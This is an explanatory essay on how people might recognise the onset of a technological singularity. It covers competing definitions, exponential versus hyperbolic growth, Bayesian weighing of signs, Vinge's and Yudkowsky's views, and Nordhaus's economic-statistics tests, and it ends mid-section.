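# Signs that a technological singularity has begun: economic signals and capability milestones

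## What it would mean to recognise a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines surpass human intelligence, after which technical progress or economic growth speeds up sharply. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in print in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term and found three main groups among them: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an explosion of intelligence. Two related terms are narrower. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and takeoff means the period, slow or fast, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

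Essayists have discussed for decades how people would recognise the start of a singularity, and it is now a policy question too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urges governments to consider requiring AI companies to report the data that would reveal the onset of such a transition. Which data would be needed depends on how "singularity" is defined.

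### Three senses of the word

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes more concretely what people would see, with development far faster than in any previous science and giant strides every month in medicine and other pressing problems. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

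Chan and colleagues use the same term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The decisive evidence for this would come from AI research, where AI systems would have to improve at a rising rate because of work done by AI systems. The cause is harder to check than the rate, because almost every technology feeds back into its own production (better chips run better chip-design software). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore separates ordinary feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, computing hardware or any other outside input. A company whose models improve faster each year while its staff and data centres also multiply has not shown self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of the research would not prove it either, because a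 fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each new idea were sufficiently harder to find than the last.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word with a different emphasis. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) centred the idea on the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, through AI or another route such as enhanced human brains. He described this event as "a point where our old models must be discarded" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. On this view, people would recognise a singularity by the appearance of a superhuman intellect, followed by the failure of forecasts that used to work. Failed forecasts are a poor warning sign because they become visible only afterwards and because wars and financial crises also cause them. In a later talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge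 (2010) still thought life after the event was unknowable but called the run-up "a more tractable question".

Vinge's singularity does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", an idea he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. People are bad at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, so for a long time little seems to happen. Machine intelligence then passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising at the same rate, so an observer who looked only for acceleration would miss the takeover.

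The economic sense of a singularity is the easiest to state in numbers. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a boundary in computing and AI after which economic growth accelerates sharply. By this definition, impressive machines are not enough unless growth in the national accounts also accelerates. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year on average between 1940 and 2012, but stresses that this does not necessarily imply faster growth in the whole economy, which also needs labour, energy and materials. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, expected computers to do anything a person can do, yet expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong to combine these predictions, because machines that could duplicate people would probably make productivity soar. If Simon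 was right, though, growth statistics could show no acceleration during events that Good or Vinge would have called a singularity.

Fast progress might also satisfy an economist's definition of a singularity without satisfying Vinge's. He remarked that without superhuman minds, such progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group concerned with advanced AI, argued that the schools of thought support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong ones. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast assumes that the future remains predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that progress keeps its old pace, which contradicts Good.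 A trend that runs exactly on schedule is thus evidence for steady exponential change, and some evidence that no explosion has started.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument about signs of a singularity concerns whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and each take 16 years to double. The exponential one keeps doubling every 16 years, while the hyperbolic one takes 8 years for its next doubling, then 4, 2 and 1.

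| Size | Year, if every doubling takes 16 years | Year, if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 |
| 8 | 48 | 28 |
| 16 | 64 | 30 |
| 32 | 80 | 31 |

Doubling times of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years add up to 31 years. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on, which add up to one more year, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 32.

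The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. If the hyperbolic quantity follows the smooth curve 32/(32 − *t*), where *t* is the year, it stands at 1.33 in year 8, slightly below the exponential one at 1.41. Someone who waits for two complete doublings, to be sure that the second was faster, finds out in year 24, with 8 years left before the singularity. Each further doubling takes half of the remaining time, so waiting for a third leaves 4 years and waiting for a fourth leaves 2.

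Ord (2026) sets out the usual formula in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Some measure of AI capability, *A*, changes at a rate of *k* × *A*^*r*, where *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic (the table uses *r* = 2). If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

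Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, a possibility that is easy to miss from the formula. This happens if the rate of change is *A* × log *A*. Doubling times of 16, 8, 5⅓ and 4 years (16 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) behave much like this, because they keep shrinking but their sum grows without limit. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but does not by itself imply a finite date. On Ord's analysis, a finite date requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero, where the generation time is how long it takes to get from an AI system to its improved successor.

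Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He expects some limit to slow growth before the date when the curve would reach infinity, much as exponential growth often turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. A hyperbola can still describe a long period of growth better than an exponential.

A hyperbolic curve can also fit data for a long time and then stop fitting. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. The typical error was about 7%, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. During the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). From about 1993 population growth fell behind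 the curve, partly because birth rates were declining. The good fit over two millennia was therefore a poor guide to the last few decades before the supposed date, which are the decades that matter to anyone watching for a singularity.

### What a good indicator needs

An indicator of the transition should move early enough for people to act on it, and rarely move when no transition is under way. Outsiders should be able to read it. It should also be hard to game, because companies have products to sell and regulators to satisfy, and because a test score loses meaning once developers train their systems to raise it.

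These demands are hard to meet together. The research loop that Good described runs inside a handful of companies, which use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research could therefore happen without outsiders seeing it. They propose tracking its onset by the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of AI progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency. Some companies voluntarily publish such figures, but the coverage is incomplete and uneven. National statistics offices publish their figures openly and don't sell AI models, but their figures can reflect a change in AI only after firms have put it to use.

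Economists sort business-cycle indicators by timing. Leading indicators change before the economy does, as building permits tend to fall before a recession. Coincident indicators, such as industrial production, change with the economy, and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, change afterwards. Lagging indicators are still useful for confirming what has happened. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

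Whether an indicator of a singularity is leading, coincident or lagging depends on which kind of singularity is meant. The share of AI research that AI systems carry out is a coincident indicator of an intelligence explosion, and perhaps a leading indicator of an economic singularity. GDP growth is coincident by definition in Nordhaus's sense, but it would probably lag behind the intelligence explosion that Good described. Economists can check the timing of a business-cycle indicator against dozens of past recessions. Nobody has seen a machine singularity, so calling any measure of one "leading" depends on a model of how the transition would unfold.

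### How far a sign should move belief

Good was a Bayesian statistician who treated probabilities as degrees of belief, to be revised as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, so that new data could in principle change his mind. Signs of a singularity can be assessed the same way, using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a sign is if the transition has begun than if it has not.

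If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the transition has begun, then it has begun in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds that match this belief. A sign that would appear with probability 0.8 if the transition had begun shows up in 80 of those 100. Once the observer sees the sign, the probability that the transition has begun depends on how many of the other 900 worlds also show it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the transition has begun, and that a sign appears with probability 0.8 if it has. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the transition has begun in 100, and 80 of those show the sign. If the sign also appears with probability 0.4 when the transition has not begun, perhaps because ordinary investment booms produce it too, then 360 of the other 900 worlds show it. The transition has begun in 80 of the 440 worlds with the sign, so seeing it should raise the observer's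 belief from 10% to about 18%. The likelihood ratio is 2. If the sign appears without the transition with probability only 0.05, then 45 of the 900 worlds show it, and belief should rise to 64% (80 out of 125). The likelihood ratio is then 16, although the probability of the sign appearing when the transition has begun is still 0.8.

Silence carries information too. If the sign fails to appear, belief should fall to between 2% and 4% in either version of the example.

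Several weak signs can add up if they are independent. Two signs with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the observer's probability that a singularity has begun from 10% to about 31%. If a single wave of enthusiasm for AI causes both signs, the second adds almost no evidence.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability that the sign would appear without a transition. Advocates of a sign usually explain why a singularity would produce it, and say less about what else could. Vinge did consider the alternative. He wrote in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would manage to automate the design work needed for further gains. Nordhaus, with data to 2012, found that chip progress had perhaps slowed, but that parallel and cloud computing appeared to have made up for it in many uses. This is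 only weak evidence for the singularity Vinge expected, since computing could keep getting cheaper for decades with no superhuman machine in prospect.

### The kinds of sign proposed

Researchers, investors and forecasters have proposed signs of the following kinds:

- social and cultural symptoms, such as those Vinge listed in 1993
- national statistics on output, productivity, investment and the share of income that goes to owners of capital
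- long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates after expected inflation, and the movement of bond yields when companies release new AI models
- stock prices, the revenue of AI companies and spending on AI infrastructure
- capability milestones, meaning tasks or test scores that AI reaches for the first time, and the trends that connect them
- AI R&D automation, meaning the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do, or the speed-up this brings

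## Vernor Vinge's signs, and whether observers would understand the transition

Vernor Vinge is best known for claiming that nobody can see past a singularity, but between 1993 and 2010 he also wrote repeatedly about what people might see beforehand. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised an audience of computing specialists not to rely on any single forecast, however sophisticated the trend behind it. He thought they should work out several credible futures and watch for symptoms of each, though he admitted that this would not cover every surprise. The symptoms he listed himself are mostly social and qualitative, and he gave reasons why they might appear too late to help.

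### The symptoms of 1993

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to have good press for some time, since computers were still far weaker than brains. As the singularity came closer, he thought, other symptoms would appear:

- Science-fiction writers already found that careful extrapolation led them to "an opaque wall across the future". People in other creative fields would run into it too. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once everyday technology could produce anything visible.
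- Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and truly productive work would fall to an ever smaller elite. Technological unemployment, which people had long predicted, would finally arrive.
- Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace.

The spread of ideas is the weakest of these signs. A month after Vinge presented the essay, the physics laboratory CERN released the World Wide Web software to the public. Ideas would have spread faster over the next decades whether or not superhuman machines were on the way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

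The writers' wall did spread, at least within science fiction. By 2005 Vinge estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure stories had post-human or transhuman characters in the background, and he noticed that many authors felt obliged to explain why a singularity was not at the centre of their stories. But many of these authors knew Vinge's forecast, and a sign that people produce because they have heard a forecast is poor evidence that it is right.

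Unemployment is a better symptom because it could fail to appear and statisticians already measure it. However, Vinge set no threshold or date, and recessions raise unemployment too. Automation can also take over drudgery without causing lasting unemployment. Vinge noted that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design were already relieving people of low-level drudgery in 1993, but three decades of such tools brought no lasting rise in American unemployment.

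None of these symptoms would show when the singularity itself would arrive. Vinge expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined one of them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

### The 2008 essay and a takeoff lasting hours

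Vinge (2008) returned to the subject in *Signs of the singularity*, the closing article in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Zorpette and Horgan (2008) introduced the issue's debate in *The Singularity*, and Horgan, a science journalist, dismissed the idea as a religious vision. Most of the signs Vinge discussed came from other people.

One of Vinge's signs used an image from the economist Robin Hanson, who pictured the tasks only people can do as land and the tasks machines can do as the sea around it. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the 1900s the rising water had left an archipelago. Vinge suggested asking whether any of the islands was safe. Observers can track which tasks still require people, and the image could turn out wrong if machines stopped taking over new ones. The change is hard to measure, though, because one kind of work may employ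 millions of people and another only a few hundred, and new kinds appear as old ones are automated.

Another sign was hardware powerful enough to support roughly human performance. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain's raw computing power with the trend in computers and projected that such hardware would be available by 2010. Horgan gave a simple version of the calculation in the same issue. A quadrillion synapses, each handling about ten signals a second, perform 10 quadrillion operations a second, which he expected supercomputers to exceed within a decade. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, but no human-level AI arrived with it, so hardware parity is at most a precondition. The threshold is also disputed. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain's true capacity might be many orders of magnitude greater.

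In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) objected to the method of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge largely agreed about forecasting and wrote that anyone who used trends for outright prediction was asking for embarrassment. He claimed only that trends in computing, and a much longer trend in life towards greater complexity, raised the possibility of a singularity.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing alongside Zorpette and Horgan, expected "a period, not an event", in which machines would become more intelligent generation by generation. He also suggested that some kind of general AI might already exist on Google's servers without anyone knowing. At a conference in 2007, he had asked Peter Norvig, then a senior scientist at Google, whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its network. Norvig said it had not. His answer is weak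 evidence, because neither had said what such a property would look like.

Vinge responded by asking which kinds of singularity people could deny. He described five routes: superhuman AI, closer links between people and computers, biological improvement of the brain, the internet together with its users, and "Digital Gaia", a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. The internet route would leave the most room for argument, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because ordinary objects would behave strangely. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book about the singularity, recounts a more extreme example from an earlier lecture, in which Vinge imagined someone looking west soon after the event and seeing a mountain range they did not remember.

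Vinge also argued that the transition could be very fast, in a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces. He imagined a research group trying variations on its general theory until one experiment worked and transformed the world "in just a matter of hours". Gizmodo took him to mean that a fast takeoff was probable, but he wrote only that it was possible, and gave two reasons.

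The first was Slammer, a computer worm that in January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. It spread that quickly because it only had to copy a few hundred bytes of finished code onto existing computers. Slammer is evidence that a finished program can spread very fast if it is small enough to run on the machines it reaches, but not of how quickly anyone, human or machine, could invent a superhuman program.

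He also pointed to the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals. But this ratio of speeds does not by itself show that the transition would take hours. A thousandfold speed-up would compress a century of change into about five weeks. Compressing it into four hours would require a speed-up of more than 200,000-fold.

Whether signs are useful depends on how long the transition takes. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". Monthly statistics could not warn of such a takeoff. A soft takeoff would take years, but people might still argue about exactly when it began and ended.

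Vinge (2010), the notes for a talk to AI researchers, used a slower comparison than his earlier work. He wrote that the closest precedent might be the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. That took millions of years, and he thought the coming era could bring as much variety in decades. When friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule, he said it was. He answered only "maybe 'yes'" to the question of whether people had learned more about the run-up, which he considered more tractable than life afterwards.

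Vinge named driverless cars and machine translation as things to watch over the next few years. Both later improved greatly, though human drivers and translators remained in work long after 2010. Vinge had allowed for failure, adding that any problems AI could not solve would be "revelations in themselves". As in 2005, he also compared the developments to an avalanche, where people can know that a slope is dangerous without knowing when the snow will move.

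### A list that nothing could count against

From 2008 to 2012, Andrew Davison, a computer-vision researcher at Imperial College London, kept a running list of signs called *Singularity Indicators*. He posted examples of technology and news that, in his words, "generally serve to reinforce my view" that progress was accelerating. He added Dropbox in October 2008 because keeping files the same on several computers had recently been a tricky problem. A year later he bought a smartphone and marvelled that it made nearly every gadget he had bought in 20 years obsolete. In November 2010 he added the Kinect, Microsoft's depth-sensing camera for its games console. Other entries include Spotify, an automated supermarket warehouse and a monkey that learned to move a robot arm by brain activity alone.

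These were real advances, and several surprised an expert. But smartphones would appear both in a world approaching a singularity and in one where cheaper chips only led to better consumer electronics, so they don't show which world we are in. Davison also collected only things that supported his view, so his list could never count against it.

Small errors in weighing such entries add up. Suppose a reader thinks each one is just 5% more likely if a singularity is coming, a likelihood ratio of 1.05. Thirty independent entries would then have a combined ratio of about 4.3, and would raise a belief of 10% to about 32%. But the entries are not independent, because most of them depend on the same fall in the cost of computing, so their combined ratio is far lower.

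Davison did record disagreement. In July 2011 he asked leading roboticists at a meeting in Berlin about the singularity and found most of them highly sceptical, partly because robots still struggled to handle everyday objects. That October he linked to an article by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves arguing that a "complexity brake" would delay human-level AI. A week later he added Ray Kurzweil's reply, which he found rather convincing. He did not remove anything from the list or change its direction in response to the roboticists' doubts or the article. He also listed magazine and newspaper articles about the singularity as evidence that people were taking the idea seriously, so publicity could count as progress.

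Davison's list should not discredit the guess behind it, which has held up better than most of his indicators. He replied to the roboticists that general AI might be only a question of scale, and that the software might "drop into place" once the hardware was available. In late 2012, some months after he stopped updating the page, a neural network trained on two graphics processors won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped start the modern boom in AI.

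In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) also described what failure would look like. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which puzzled enthusiasts in 2040 wander around old people's homes asking where the singularity is. Nobody learns to write the software that powerful hardware makes possible, and software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Demand for better chips then falls because nobody can use them properly, and manufacturers slow down even though they have reached no physical limit. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving because its structure is simple and regular.

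He had proposed a numerical version in his September 2005 talk, as a joke law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Under this law, each fixed improvement in software would require machines ten times as powerful. An observer who wrote down both lists in advance could count how many entries on each came true. Brooks's contribution to the 2008 issue is also easier to test than Davison's page. He named four abilities that a true general AI would need: to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. He thought this might take 10 years or 100.

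### Whether people could understand it

The 2007 talk also contains Vinge's most vivid statement of unknowability, that events after a singularity are as unimaginable to people now "as opera is to a flatworm". Hanson had collected replies to this line of thought in 1998. No single reply sets out the full case that people could understand a singularity while they lived through it, but together they supply its four premises:

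1. A mind can understand the general nature of another mind if it can think abstractly and knows enough about minds. It need not be equally intelligent.
2. Humans can think abstractly, and groups of humans can understand things that no member understands alone.
3. The people closest to the change keep learning while it happens.
4. The change is slow enough for this learning to keep up.

If all four are true, at least some people would understand the transition as it took place.

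Hanson argued for the first two. Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans are capable of it, and their sciences of mind already describe many possible minds, including some more capable than their own. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, compared the gap between humans and superhuman minds to the gap between an old computer and a faster one with more memory. He saw no reason to believe that anything differed from humans in the more basic way that a computer differs from a wristwatch.

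This comparison has a limit, because a slow computer may not finish in time a calculation that it could do in principle. Sullivan granted this. He claimed only that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did "given time and data", and accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster might overwhelm everyone else. Hanson's claim about groups has a similar limit. Engineers today understand how to train a large neural network, but usually cannot trace why it gives a particular answer. They understand the network's general nature, which is all that Hanson promised, but this may not be enough to predict what the network will do next.

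Sullivan also supplied the third premise. He thought progress looks bewildering mainly to someone who imagines standing still while it happens. He found it implausible that even the people causing a singularity would be unable to follow it. Vinge was closer to this view than he is known for. In 2005 he hoped that technology for amplifying human intelligence would let researchers keep up "as events slide closer and closer to the edge", and in 2010 he thought humans were well placed to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. But the premise applies to few people, perhaps only the staff of the companies where the change starts.

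Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which concerns speed. The philosopher Max More argued in the same collection that even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge's 1993 essay instead describes a machine that thinks a million times faster than its owners. It would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds, and would have more than 13,000 years to think during a five-day working week of human discussion. Nobody could follow such a machine if it could do most of its work by thinking, but people might have months or years to study what it was doing if it had to wait for factories and laboratories.

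*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, is the best-known recent version of the slow picture. Altman describes progress as a smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He argues that people adapt, so each wonder soon becomes routine and then a minimum expectation. This claim is more about comfort than comprehension, since people can get used to a technology without understanding it, as most smartphone users have. People who quickly get used to each new ability may also be less likely to notice how much has changed.

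In his 1998 reply, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the claims that progress will become almost vertical, that superintelligence will arrive, and that the future will be unpredictable. He doubted that the third would follow even if the first two were true. Superintelligent machines would have values that their makers had influenced, and he suggested that anyone who knew those values could predict roughly where the world would end up. He conceded that the details might be too hard to work out, and that people might have no feel for what life in such a world was like.

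Understanding the mechanism of a transition, noticing that it has begun and predicting its outcome are therefore separate abilities. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster knows the rules and can predict the result, but cannot predict the moves and may not notice which one decided the game. Similarly, a reader of I. J. Good's 1965 paper can understand how machines might design better machines without knowing whether they have started to do so. Vinge's unknowability applies mainly to the outcome, whereas Hanson's and Sullivan's arguments are mainly about the mechanism and could be right even if nobody recognised the start of the transition until it was well under way.

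### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is about how people notice things, especially as a group. It begins with an experiment from the 1960s in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. When people sat there alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three subjects sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. When two of the three were actors who ignored it, only 10% of the real subjects reported it. Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm ends this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially safe to leave.

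Yudkowsky argues that no event in AI will do the same. He accepts that there will be smoke, but expects that people will always be able to argue about what it means. One of his reasons is that even inventors can think their technology is far away shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Another is that AI experts have no settled theory of which achievements come just before human-level AI. When Yudkowsky asked a conference panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years, the panel was slow to answer. Experts who can't say what the last steps look like will not recognise them when they happen, and can explain away each new result as something that never required real intelligence.

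Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm is the wrong model for how people come to act on a danger. She questioned whether fear of embarrassment explains the smoke experiments as well as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Other people's calm is also evidence that there is no fire, so a subject who stays seated may be mistaken rather than afraid of embarrassment. She also argued that groups often respond to ambiguous threats without a single signal, as evidence accumulates and conversation gradually makes concern respectable.

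Later events have given each of them some support. In the 2008 *Spectrum* issue, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. In a 2023 interview, he said that recent AI systems had overturned his beliefs and that he feared they would soon eclipse humanity. He changed his mind after watching the systems improve, without any alarm. In the same year, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This is the kind of gradual, public shift that Grace described. Yet other experts saw the same systems and did not change their minds, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

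Even if Yudkowsky is right that no sign will bring agreement, an individual observer, a company or a government can still use each sign to revise its own estimate of the probability that a singularity has begun, without waiting for others to agree. The lack of a sign that everyone accepts matters most for measures that everyone has to take at once.

### Declarations that the singularity has begun

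A public statement by the head of a leading laboratory is about the closest anyone has come to raising an alarm. On 4 January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that one possible meaning was that we can't know when the critical moment in a takeoff happens. On 10 June he opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

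Altman's evidence was that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that some scientists reported being two or three times as productive, and that AI was helping researchers build better AI. He called this last development a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and acknowledged that it was different from a system that rewrites its own code without human help. His forecasts included systems that would probably find novel insights in 2026 and robots that might do real-world tasks in 2027. In effect, he claimed that he understood the mechanism, had noticed the start and could predict some of the outcome.

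His claim to have noticed the start is the hardest to defend, because it conflicts with his own description of the curve. If progress always looks flat behind and vertical ahead, then 2025 looks the same to people living through it as 2015 did, and the curve gives no reason to choose either year as the beginning. His event horizon metaphor has a similar problem, because general relativity predicts that a traveller falling through the event horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it.

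In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "We have entered the Singularity" to a post by David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. Holz had written that he had completed more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. His experience was a sign of a large gain in one programmer's productivity, but by itself it was not evidence that machines had surpassed human intelligence or that progress was self-reinforcing.

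Neither declaration brought agreement. People who already expected a singularity could read them as confirmation, and sceptics could read them as advertising, because both men were raising very large sums for AI. Suppose a laboratory head would make such a statement with probability 0.9 if a transition had begun and 0.6 if it had not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise an observer's belief from 10% to about 14%. A declaration would be stronger evidence if it went against the speaker's interests, or if it came with internal data that outsiders could check.

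In his editorial *The Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Terry Bisson announced that the singularity "has already happened" and that "We missed it." He meant the change that his mother's generation saw, from a world of firelight and horses to one in which no two cities are more than a long day's journey apart. In his view, this change followed an S-curve that is already levelling off. Bisson and Altman disagree more about which changes to call the singularity than about what changes people have lived through.

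## William Nordhaus's tests on economic statistics

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a 2018 Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs of a singularity that depend less on personal impressions than lists of news items and declarations do. He built a model of economic growth that can produce a singularity, worked out which official statistics would change as one approached, and checked them for the United States. He circulated his paper in 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in an economics journal in 2021.

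In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In the opening of the published version, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls this conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning. Some figures may also have changed between the two versions. *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), the files accompanying the article, contains a simulation spreadsheet last changed in October 2016 but a productivity spreadsheet last changed in September 2019. The 2017 revision uses data that end between 2012 and 2016, long before the current AI boom. A monthly tracker from Stanford now covers more recent readings.

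### Why growth settles down or runs away

Nordhaus remarks that people may love their iPhones but cannot eat the electronic output. His model shows when cheaper computing would nevertheless speed up the whole economy. Its two inputs are labour, which stands for everything that grows slowly, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly every year. The economy invests a fixed share of its output in more information capital.

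The long-run result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another when relative prices change. Suppose information capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more of it relative to labour, so its share of their spending rises. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only about 8% more, which does not make up for the lower price, so its share falls. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share stays the same.

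Output growth is an average of the growth of the two inputs, weighted by their shares:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

Effective capital means the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. Because it grows faster than labour, it keeps getting cheaper relative to labour, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **Elasticity below 1.** Capital's share shrinks towards zero, so growth falls towards the growth rate of labour, and output per person stops rising. Computers keep improving, but the economy is short of something they can't replace.
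- **Elasticity of exactly 1.** Capital's share stays constant and growth settles at a constant rate. If capital's share is a third, its quality improves by 10% a year and labour is constant, the economy settles at 5% a year. (In the long run the amount of capital grows as fast as output, and 5% is a third of 10% plus 5%.)
- **Elasticity above 1.** Capital's share rises towards 100%, and output becomes proportional to effective capital. Growth then has no upper limit.

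Growth keeps accelerating in the last case because capital produces more capital. Suppose the quality of capital improves by 10% a year and savings add 5% a year to its amount, so that output grows by 15%. After about seven years, each unit of capital produces twice as much, so the same saving rate adds 10% a year to the amount of capital and output grows by 20%. Growth reaches 30% after 14 years and 50% after 21. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the extreme case, where robots can replace workers perfectly and get better at building robots. The number of robots doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on.

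Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. With slower growth in capital, the pattern was the same but the singularity took much longer to arrive. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80. Almost all income went to owners of capital, but the economy grew faster than labour's share of it shrank. A falling labour share, rather than falling wages, is therefore a sign of this kind of singularity. Trammell and Korinek show that wages can fall under other assumptions, for example if investors move capital out of equipment that workers use and into robots.

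*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus does not distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that merely keeps accelerating. His equation for the runaway case describes growth that keeps accelerating, because the growth rate rises exponentially and so stays finite at any date. For practical purposes, Nordhaus dates the singularity to when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate that would double the economy in less than four years.

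Growth could pass this threshold without accelerating forever. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that also needs a fixed resource, such as land, which earns a constant 5% of income. If machines can replace workers, capital's share rises from about a third to 95%, and growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, up from 1.5 times. With technological progress of 1% a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year.

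### Why demand alone is not enough

Consumers could also speed up growth by changing what they buy. The economist William Baumol described the opposite process, known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while factories now make far more goods per worker. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. If people keep buying nearly as many concerts, a growing share of spending goes to activities whose productivity hardly improves, which slows overall growth.

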